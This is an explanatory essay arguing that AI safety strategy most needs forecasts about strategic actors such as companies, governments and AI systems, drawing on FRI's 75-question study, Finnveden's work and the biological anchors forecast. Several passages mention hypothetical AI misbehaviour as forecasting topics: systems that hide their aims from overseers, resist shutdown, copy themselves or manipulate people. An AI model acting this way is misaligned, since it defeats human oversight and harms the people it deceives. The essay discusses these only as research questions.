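# Why the forecasts most useful for AI safety strategy are about strategic actors

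## The argument and the terms it uses

AI forecasting includes both people predicting how AI will develop and AI systems making predictions. People who work on AI safety care about both. They have to commit money and staff before they know how capable the next systems will be, what the companies that build them will do, or which laws will apply. Some of them want society to build good forecasting AI before more dangerous kinds of AI arrive, so that it can advise on them. How useful that would be depends on what the AI has to predict. A system with no knowledge of people might be able to answer the useful questions if they are mostly about chips and benchmark scores, but it might not if they are mostly about what companies, governments and other AI systems will choose to do.

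Suppose that in December 2026 a small nonprofit that tests AI models has to decide whether to hire ten auditors. On 3 December the White House's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set dates for four goals of their accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The nonprofit could get a lot of work or none, depending on whom the companies pick and how seriously they take the date.

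Congress might create demand too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up federal testing of advanced models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to do the testing, so either could keep ten new auditors busy for years. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, and the government might then hire the nonprofit's auditors away. Even complete knowledge of testing methods and the pace of AI progress might therefore not be enough for the nonprofit to make this decision correctly.

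The companies, the president and Congress are all *strategic actors*, meaning their choices depend on what they expect others to do. A company may accept a strict auditor if it thinks its rivals will, and look for a lenient one if it thinks they won't. An AI system can also be a strategic actor.

### Why build forecasting AI first

The plan is a case of *differential development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, take low-emission technology as their model, since it limits the harm from climate change by arriving in time to replace higher-emission technology. They add that the approach works only if someone can anticipate what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. The approach therefore depends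 on forecasting even before anyone proposes to build forecasters.

Applied to AI, the idea can work with quite small changes in timing. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that speeding up a protective capability by a few months could make it available before the danger it addresses. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours this over slowing the dangerous capability, because a delay often needs broad agreement, while anyone can build a useful tool and fewer people will object. One worry is that work on any AI application hastens AI as a whole. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for something like negotiation software and would count it as a drawback where it is larger. Forecasting is probably one of the harder cases, because better general reasoning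 helps both forecasters and AI researchers.

Lukas Finnveden argues for this kind of tool in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people find out what is true. Finnveden distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technology. The first kind includes AI for forecasting, philosophy, policy development and geopolitical strategy, and the second includes AI for coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for the first kind to advance ahead of the second, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse, which better understanding could reduce.

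It is less clear whether anyone can improve building and understanding separately. Finnveden points out that builders usually get quicker feedback and can use more precise mathematics, while people trying to understand the world have to draw on messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. If so, different methods will improve each, and a funder can choose between them. There are exceptions, as Finnveden says, such as short-range forecasting, where events settle the question within months and anyone can score the answer.

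The argument rests on Finnveden's view that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". He thinks hardly any powerful people want a takeover, but many underestimate the chance of one. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, his probability of takeover would "more than halve". This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. It also assumes that people's beliefs about the risk are already sound, and a somewhat better forecasting tool would improve those beliefs only partway to that point.

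Forethought's 2026 work makes this more urgent. In an essay on how AI could improve or damage people's grasp of the world, Forethought argued that these changes reinforce themselves, because good reasoning tools make it easier for people to recognise other good tools, while bad ones make it harder. The order in which developers build such tools could therefore have lasting effects. *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that as AI does more of the research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power could build strong tools quickly. Some of those tools might mislead their users in ways nobody can detect. Forethought worries less about this in forecasting, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

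### The argument in four steps

Forecasting strategic actors would require *social modeling*, which means predicting actors from their incentives, beliefs, intentions or likely reactions. Some safety researchers would rather build AI without it, because a system that models people well is better able to manipulate them. The argument against leaving it out is that the forecasts most useful for AI safety strategy are about strategic actors.

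1. The main benefit of building forecasting AI early is better strategic decisions. This is wrong if most of the benefit comes some other way, for instance from engineers choosing better safety techniques, or if leaders who receive better forecasts go on deciding as before.
2. The forecasts that would change those decisions are mostly about actors. A value-of-information calculation, which estimates how much an answer would improve a decision, would refute this if technical questions came out on top.
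3. Forecasting actors well takes social modeling. This fails if trends and base rates predict companies and governments as accurately as forecasters who also reason about motives.
4. So a forecaster without social modeling loses much of the benefit. This fails, even if the rest holds, where people can cheaply supply the missing part. The nonprofit's director may know Congress well and want a machine only for everything else.

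Leaders may indeed go on deciding as before. Forethought notes that local incentives sometimes keep groups from outcomes that would benefit all of them, such as a joint slowdown of AI development. A company that knows the exact risk may still race if it expects its rivals to. Finnveden, however, expects that a state that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the race at home, and he is fairly optimistic that countries would stop an international race if everyone involved put the chance at 20% or more. These expectations are themselves forecasts about how strategic actors would react.

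The claim that the decisive forecasts are about actors also follows less directly from Finnveden's essay than it seems to. The belief he most wants people to get right is the probability of an AI takeover, and a good part of that is technical, such as what a training method does to a system's goals. But a system that hides its aims because it expects its overseers to check is a strategic actor too, so even this question is partly about actors. Policy development and geopolitical strategy are entirely about actors. An AI that is good at understanding, in Finnveden's sense, must therefore be able to model people.

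### One question at five degrees

Ways of forecasting differ in how much they assume about the minds involved. The differences are easiest to see when they address the same question, such as whether the United States will enact a law by the end of 2027 that requires outside testing of the most capable AI models.

*Trend extrapolation* continues the past course of a quantity without considering who drives it. Here there are at least two quantities to choose from, and their trends give no basis for trusting one over the other. AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, so a forecaster who extrapolates from enacted laws will answer "almost certainly not". But Hashim and colleagues report that serious bills have multiplied within months, and a forecaster who extrapolates from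 those will be more hopeful.

*Reference-class forecasting* starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Most bills in Congress die, so a forecaster who uses all bills as the class will give any one bill a few per cent chance of becoming law. If an opposition majority has passed the bill under a hostile president, earlier bills passed in that situation are a closer match, but there are far fewer of them. Choosing that class also takes some social modeling, since the forecaster has to judge that the president's hostility matters.

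*Incentive modeling* predicts what an actor will do from its options and payoffs, as game theory does. Democrats take over both chambers in January, after midterm elections in which voters showed their unhappiness about AI, so the party gains by passing an AI bill. The president can sign or veto it, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Working backwards from those outcomes, the Democrats choose between a mild bill that the president would sign and a strong one that he would veto and that they could campaign on in 2028. If the campaign issue is worth more to them than the mild law, a law becomes less likely, even though the party wants one.

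*Belief and intention modeling*, or theory of mind, means predicting what an actor will do from what it thinks and wants. Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, yet his own task force has just set a date for outside audits. He may object to any binding rules, or he may object only to other people's rules and be willing to sign the MONITOR Act, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Both readings fit the public record, but they lead to very different probabilities that he would sign the act.

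*Influence modeling* predicts how a message or a move would change what an actor does. Examples include predicting whether a law would become more likely if all six companies endorsed the MONITOR Act in February, or which argument would persuade an undecided senator. Of the five abilities, this one is the closest to manipulation, because an honest advocate and a manipulator need the same predictions.

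A proposal to deny an AI forecaster social modeling therefore means little unless it specifies the degree of modeling to be banned. If only influence modeling is banned, the forecaster can still analyze the veto game and guess what the president is thinking. It would have only two conflicting trend lines and "a few per cent" to offer if everything beyond base rates were banned.

The tools that people are now designing mix the degrees. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecaster that looks up reference classes, an analyst that lists the likely incentives behind a public statement, and a scenario planner in which a language model makes each actor's decisions. Forethought warns that whoever can afford the strongest foresight might use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. It also says that base rates help least on some of the most important questions, which is a problem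 for anyone who hopes to rely on base rates alone.

### Scores and conditions

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the companies meeting their auditor deadline and 30% to a Senate vote on a testing bill by March. The companies meet the deadline, and the Senate does not vote by March. The score is (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

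A forecaster can get a low Brier score without being able to tell which events will happen. If 10 bills in 100 pass, a forecaster who gives every bill a 10% chance scores (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. A fair test of social modeling therefore has to compare it with forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event given that another happens. The nonprofit might put its chance of enough paid work at 70% if Congress passes a bill that relies on independent testers, and at 20% otherwise. If the bill has a 10% chance of passing, the overall chance of enough work is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the bill has a 40% chance, it is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. If hiring pays off only when the overall chance is above one in three, raising the forecast for the bill from 10% to 40% would change the nonprofit's decision from not hiring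 to hiring, even though it has learned nothing new about AI.

In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden rates conditional forecasts as even more helpful when they depend on events that the person asking can affect. However, the 70% describes worlds in which the bill passes, and public alarm may already make companies buy audits in those worlds. If the nonprofit got the bill passed by lobbying, it might gain much less than the 50-point gap suggests.

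Three questions show how far a forecast rests on social modeling: what exactly must the forecaster predict, which part depends on someone's choice, and what could be predicted from trends and base rates alone? For the auditor deadline, the event is six companies hiring outside auditors by 31 December, and someone has to decide whether a friendly consultancy counts. Nearly all of it depends on choice. The companies choose whom to hire and when, and the White House chooses whether to make trouble for a company that misses the date. There is no trend to extrapolate, since these are the accord's first deadlines. Earlier voluntary pledges with deadlines could supply a base rate, but it would be the same for all six companies, and the nonprofit needs to know which of them will call.

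## Which questions about AI risk are worth most: a 2024 study of 75 questions

The nonprofit in the auditing example needed to know what Congress and six companies would do. But the argument's second premise requires that such forecasts matter most in general, which one invented case can't show. Comparing them with answers to technical questions requires a way to measure how much an answer is worth.

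### What an answer is worth to a funder

Suppose a funder can back one of two projects. Research on verification would help governments check that nobody is breaking an agreement to slow AI development. It is worth 10 if governments make such an agreement and 0 if they don't. Better security at AI labs is worth 4 either way. The funder puts the chance of an agreement at 30%, so verification has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the funder picks security for its value of 4.

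Now suppose the funder could learn in advance whether governments will agree. If they will, the funder switches to verification and gets 10, and if they won't, it stays with security and gets 4.

Expected value with the answer = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

The value of information is therefore 5.8 − 4 = 1.8, and the funder should pay no more than that even for a perfect forecast.

Real forecasts are worth less. The funder should switch only if the chance of an agreement is above 40%, since 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a forecast that moves it from 30% to 38% doesn't change the decision and is worth nothing. A well-calibrated forecaster might report 60% a third of the time and 15% otherwise, which still averages 30%. The funder would switch after hearing 60% and expect 6, but would stay put after hearing 15% and expect 4. The average is about 4.67, compared with 4 without the forecaster, so this forecaster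 is worth about 0.67.

A perfect forecast of next year's coding benchmark scores is worth nothing if the funder would choose security whatever the scores. It could be worth something if a high score would alarm governments and push the chance of an agreement above 40%, but the funder would then need someone who can predict how governments would react as well as the score itself.

The example favours questions about actors only because of how it is set up. Suppose the funder instead has to choose between two safety techniques. One is worth 10 if future models go on writing out their reasoning and 0 if they stop, and the other is worth 4 either way. If the chance that models go on doing so is the same 30%, finding out whether they will is worth 1.8, and that question is largely technical. The arithmetic doesn't show which case is more common, so the premise needs evidence about the questions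 that people in the field face.

### How the study found and scored its questions

The most direct evidence comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study that interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the "ultimate question" of whether AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. Interviewees then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their answer a lot, usually for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Linking the events gives a conditional tree, in which each branch has a new probability of extinction.

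The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of the 75 and on ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

From these answers McCaslin and colleagues calculated a value of information, but in a different sense from the funder's. It measures how far learning the answer would be expected to move a person's belief about extinction. Write U for extinction and c for the event:

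VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the old probability and q the new one:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is already almost sure that AI won't cause extinction has little left to learn. To make people comparable, the researchers divided each person's result by the most that person could possibly learn, which is the entropy of the starting belief:

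Score = VOI / (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

A question that settled the matter of extinction outright would score 100%.

One superforecaster's answers show how the formula works. This person gave a 0.5% chance to "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The person's probability of extinction was 0.1%, and it would rise to 10% if the event happened and fall to about 0.05% if it didn't. The two divergences are 0.367 and 0.00015, so the VOI is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00198. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the score is 25%. It is high despite the event's low probability because the event would raise this person's probability of extinction a hundredfold.

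Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Two popular questions scored 0.00%: whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, and whether an AI could make a full-length film to order.

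The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions. The researchers picked most of them because they had done well in an earlier round, but picked the platform questions for their popularity. The people who wrote the platform questions weren't trying to inform anyone about extinction. So the ninefold result is decent evidence that looking for informative questions helps, but the topics of those questions need separate analysis.

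### Whose choices the top questions depend on

The five highest-scoring questions all came from the interviews. The right-hand column below gives this report's judgment of what a forecaster would need to predict, which the study did not rate.

| Question | Score | Whose choices matter |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, by 2050 | 6.34% | Governments and companies after the disaster, and possibly the AI system |
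| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% | Governments, banks and others that hand such powers to AI |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | Mostly nobody in particular |
| Power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.59% | The AI system, and the developer or regulator who decides to shut it down |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% | Mostly nobody in particular |

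The large-scale deaths question resolves "yes" only if AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it, and experts judge within two years that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. A forecaster could start from how governments have responded to earlier disasters. But a government may respond less forcefully if it expects a rival to keep using the same systems, so modeling incentives would probably help.

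Base rates are more useful for forecasting administrative disempowerment. An example in the question's text is that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. Institutions already take such actions, and the forecaster has to predict how many of them they will leave to machines. Thousands of officials and managers make that choice separately, so a trend might predict much of the outcome.

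Forecasting the question about power-seeking AI takes more social modeling. The question resolves yes if developers try to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it has, for example, taken over a bank account, manipulated people or resisted control. A system that expects developers to try to disable it may hide what it is doing, and the developers may hesitate to destroy an expensive product.

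Forecasting deep learning revenue is almost entirely trend extrapolation. The pathogen question depends on what biologists think is physically possible and what it would cost. It was the 2030 question that the superforecasters most agreed was informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions may score well because they leave out whether anyone would want to misuse the technology. This counts against the premise that the most useful forecasts are about strategic actors, since leaving out people's motives may have made the question more useful.

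Three of the top five questions depend heavily on actors, including the two with the highest scores. But those two are also about terrible harm, which may be why they scored so high. One could check by rating the question about a million deaths with and without its clause on the world's response. The original 75 included a question about 10,000 deaths in a year with no such clause, but it was not among the 13 that got full ratings.

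### Evidence that points the other way

One question was whether any federal, state or local government in the United States would legally limit the amount of computing hardware available to people or companies before 2050. It scored 0.13%, about a fiftieth of the top score, which suggests that forecasts about governments were not the most valuable. The question about an arms race scored 0.26%, and on average the superforecasters would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk if one happened. The question of whether Americans would come to see AI as a bigger existential risk than climate change scored 0.12%.

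The wording of the compute and arms race questions has flaws. A single city's limit would be enough to settle the compute question, while a national law that regulated AI in another way would not count. The arms race question could be answered yes without any government taking part, if private investment was very high and no technology company was dominant. Still, we can't assume that flawed wording explains every low score for a question about governments. The pathogen question is also imperfectly worded, and it scored ten times as high as the compute question.

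Purely technical milestones did no better. Human–machine intelligence parity by 2040 scored 0.14%, almost the same as compute restrictions, and answering questions about a whole novel scored 0.05%. The superforecasters seem to have cared mainly about signs of danger, whether or not anyone's choices caused them.

The topics of the full question sets also offer little support for the premise. Social, political and economic questions made up 24% of the set derived from experts, who were asked for informative questions, and 33% of the platform set. The expert-derived set also had a smaller share of questions about AI capabilities and investment (36%, compared with 48%) and a larger share about alignment and AI harms. However, questions about strategic actors don't all fall into one category. Of the 25 expert-derived questions on alignment, five concerned power-seeking or deceptive AI, four the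 political response and four what developers think about the risks.

The questions that experts found most informative fit the premise less well. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI and, on average, put the risk of extinction at about 17%. Their top question, at 14.71%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI by 2070, meaning a highly capable system that passes the best alignment tests and convinces safety researchers. That is mostly technical, though it also depends on how hard companies try. The second question, at 10.19%, was about a mixed case in which alignment looks difficult, spending on AI is high and politicians pay little attention. McCaslin and colleagues proposed measuring that attention by comparing how often members of Congress mention AI safety with how often they mentioned Covid in 2021. Human–machine parity, which the superforecasters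 had rated low, came third at 4.19%.

### Moving a belief and improving a decision

McCaslin and colleagues chose extinction because they wanted an outcome that bears on present policy. They reason that events closely tied to such an outcome should matter to policymakers too. That is often true, but the funder's example shows that an event can be closely tied to extinction without mattering to policymakers.

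Suppose the funder thinks that governments will agree to a slowdown only if the danger becomes obvious. An agreement would then both indicate high risk and reduce it. If the two effects cancel, the funder might put the chance of extinction at 5% with or without an agreement. The question of whether governments will agree would score 0% on the study's measure, but the answer would still be worth 1.8 to the funder. The low score for compute restrictions may have a similar cause, although there is no way to check this from the study.

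Learning that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, by contrast, might double the funder's estimate of extinction risk without changing its choice between verification and security. That answer would be worth 0 to this funder, but it might be very valuable to another funder deciding whether to stockpile protective equipment.

A reader raised this problem of opposing effects when the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study. The experts thought extinction was more likely after administrative disempowerment, and the reader asked why, since a frightening incident might also push leaders to take the risk seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered each question, and suggested that this kind of incident might not prompt a useful reaction. In another of its projects, a group of worried participants, many of them the same people, had said that incidents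 with many deaths or great damage would *lower* their estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

So whether an accident is good or bad news depends on how people respond to it. This supports the premise more than the ranking does, because even a forecast of a technical failure can be hard to use without some idea of how governments will respond. It may also explain why the question about large-scale deaths scored highest. That question specifies an ineffectual response, which rules out the hopeful outcome, and the superforecasters on average rated extinction 23 times as likely if the event happened. This explanation is a guess, though, because the superforecasters were a different and far more sceptical group than the worried participants.

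The timing of an answer also matters, because a funder making a grant this year can't wait until 2050 for it. A forecaster can offer a better probability today, but that may be worth much less than the answer itself.

### What eight forecasters can show

Seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts rated each question. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group, so the order of the top five is not reliable.

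That order is fragile because a single forecaster can change it. One gave administrative disempowerment a score of 25%. The average for all eight was 3.55%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. In the one-minute round, the same person's answers had given it a score of only 1.8%. Large-scale deaths also ranked where it did because of one person's high score. Deep learning revenue came third overall, but in the one-minute round every superforecaster's answers had given it a score of zero. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was 0.03, or almost none.

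The ninefold result is more robust because it pools many questions. If administrative disempowerment had scored 0.5%, the interview questions for 2030 would still have scored roughly six times as high, on average, as the platform questions. A deliberate search seems able to find questions that are more informative about extinction than popular ones are. A sample of this size could not establish whether the best questions are about actors or technology, even if the measure were the right one.

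More forecasters would help, but more forecasts about extinction would not show which answers would change what a funder does. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction, four of the study's most informative questions, and how the answer to each would change the chance of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that language models could make it easier to write and filter questions.

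### What two opposing camps wanted to know

The Forecasting Research Institute's other project on AI risk, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

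One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in an AI system by 2030, such as copying itself without help or avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities looked like weak cruxes, which is another reason to doubt the high rank of deep learning revenue, an economic measure.

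The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. These questions are mostly about what AI systems can do and how they behave, with little about companies or governments. Some of the questions support the premise that the most useful forecasts are about strategic actors, if AI systems count as such actors, but someone who sees alignment as an engineering problem could fairly call most of the questions technical.

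A different crux, whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time, was highly informative for both camps. This is a forecast about beliefs, but one doesn't necessarily need to model those beliefs to use it, because a change of mind among well-informed peers may simply summarize new technical evidence. On longer-term questions, the camps also disagreed about how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI. They disagreed just as much about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

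The collaboration is not an independent check on the study of 75 questions, because all eight of the study's superforecasters had also taken part in the collaboration, and the worried groups in the two projects overlapped heavily. Agreement between the projects, for example on the importance of power-seeking AI, is partly due to the same people repeating their opinions.

### What a funder asked to know

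Lists of strategy questions are another kind of evidence, because they are compiled with decisions in mind. *AI safety forecasting questions* is a long list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned to improve its models of AI progress. The compilers rated each question's importance from one to three stars using their own judgment, without a value-of-information calculation.

The study gave three stars, its top rating, both to the computing power of the largest training run, which a forecaster can extrapolate, and to the amount that the American and Chinese governments will each spend on training AI by 2040, which those governments will decide. Other questions cover regulation, corporate governance, militarization and attempts to slow AI down.

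Even the part on the speed of technical progress includes a question about whether China will invade Taiwan. The stated reason is that Taiwan makes almost all the chips for the most advanced training runs. Anyone who extends the trend in computing power is therefore also assuming that China's leaders won't choose to invade. That assumption may be reasonable in most years, and a forecaster can leave it unstated until it turns out to be wrong.

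Many of the most important questions on the list are hard to score. The compilers marked some as unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, and others as needing a research project. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* similarly argues that valuable questions tend to need far more work than the few hours behind most public forecasts. The funder's 1.8 was the value of a perfect answer about what governments will do. The imperfect forecaster was worth 0.67, and a forecaster who could never move the funder past 40% would be worth nothing, however important the question.

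## Forecasting AI progress: compute, spending and benchmark scores

The computing power of the largest training run, which Open Philanthropy's list rated highly, depends on how many chips companies choose to buy and whether investors choose to keep paying for them. AI progress is therefore a good test of the argument's third premise, that forecasting actors well requires social modeling. If trends predict these choices well enough, the premise is false for at least one important kind of question.

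### The inputs and who decides them

Most numerical forecasts of AI progress start from *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Five inputs affect how fast AI improves from there.

| Input | What it measures | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | Operations per dollar | Mostly engineering and economies of scale, but also chipmakers' profit margins |
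| Willingness to spend | Dollars for chips and data centres | Choices by companies and investors, within limits that states set |
| Training length | How long the chips work on one system | A company's choice between training, experiments and serving customers |
| Algorithmic progress | How much further each operation goes | Mostly discovery, though companies choose how many researchers to hire |
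| AI's contribution to research | How much AI speeds up the other inputs | What the AI can do, and how much research companies let it do |

Multiplying the growth factors for price-performance, spending and training length gives the growth in physical compute. Multiplying that by algorithmic progress gives the growth in *effective compute*, which also includes the gains from using each operation more efficiently.

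Most of this growth comes from companies' decisions to spend more. The research group Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while the cost of buying one doubled every 13. Each year, performance grew about 2.5-fold and cost about 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought only about a third more performance than the year before. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 9/13 of the growth in performance, or roughly 70%.

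### Multiplying the inputs

Suppose that each year companies double their spending, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, training runs last 1.2 times as long, and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective.

Yearly growth in effective compute = 2 × 1.4 × 1.2 × 3 ≈ 10

If some milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, the wait follows from the growth rate:

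Years = log(1,000,000) / log(10) = 6

If investors lose patience and spending stops growing, effective compute grows only about fivefold a year and the wait rises to 8.5 years. If spending keeps doubling but algorithms improve by only 30% a year, effective compute grows about 4.4-fold a year and the wait is 9.4 years. So an error about algorithmic progress can change the forecast at least as much as an error about spending.

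AI's contribution to research affects progress through the other inputs. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research after three years, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the milestone would arrive after about five years.

### Where the biological anchors forecast went wrong

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the best-known forecast of this kind. People call it *biological anchors* because it uses quantities in biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. Its median date for such AI was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to research, which moved the date to 2043, though both dates now look late.

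In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the mistake in the forecasts, using John Crox's comparison of their inputs with Epoch AI's later figures. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on operations per dollar, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But they had ignored training length, and they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%.

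They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, against 10.7-fold in Epoch's numbers. Since they expected a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms, they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold (3.6 divided by 1.3). Epoch's figure for physical compute, which draws partly on companies' plans, is also 3.6-fold. The forecasts were therefore too low by a factor of 1.3 on physical compute and 2.3 on algorithms, so algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With that figure, algorithms still account for more than half of the error.

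This difference in growth rates matters a great deal because Alexander estimates the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take almost 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of image recognition between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than on anything as broad as human-level AI. She told readers that she had spent the least time on this input. Later research found that gains come much faster on hard tasks, because researchers have already found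 most of the savings on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been far too low.

The 200% figure is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects Epoch's claim of exponential gains in training efficiency. It argues that some of the savings have a ceiling, and that other improvements come from better data or from new kinds of training that aren't really "efficiency". If that is right, the forecasts still missed something technical, but it had less to do with algorithms.

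This counts somewhat against the premise that forecasting actors takes social modeling. Companies and investors chose how much to spend, and a fairly simple projection of that spending came close. The large error was in a technical input. Better measurements would have corrected it, but it isn't clear that knowing more about what executives wanted would have. Alexander thinks that fixing the algorithm figure alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and a forecaster could have made that correction without any knowledge of people.

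The debate did include some social modeling. The projection of spending fitted with companies' plans for data centres, which are evidence of their intentions. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also reached an earlier date than Cotra partly by thinking about what researchers would do. He argued that if existing methods were going to pay off only in the 2050s, people would work hard to find better ones and would probably succeed before then. The existing methods in fact paid off quickly, but he was right to move the date earlier, and he did so by modeling incentives that affected the input Cotra had misestimated.

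Social pressure may instead have settled the date in advance. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had started with a higher figure for algorithms, Cotra would have changed another figure to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to choose because there was only one study. The commenter pointed out that Cotra later shortened the forecast through about five other changes, none of them a simple increase in that figure. If the commenter is right, the individual inputs are poor evidence about whether technology or companies are harder to predict. Nobody can settle this from the published numbers, but Cotra's openness about the weak input makes it more likely that the inputs weren't chosen to fit a date.

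### One year of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be tested sooner. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts set the mark of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
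| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some respondents had better information than others. Most of the forecasts are still good. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who correctly expected rapid progress on these questions.

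The forecasters' worst miss, on Cybench, came partly from reasoning about incentives. Many expected companies to avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. They gave too little weight to the reasons for reporting one, such as impressing customers. Others hadn't extrapolated the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected companies to compete hard for the top score, and their forecasts were too high. Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that using a crude model of a company can make a forecast less accurate than using no model of the company at all.

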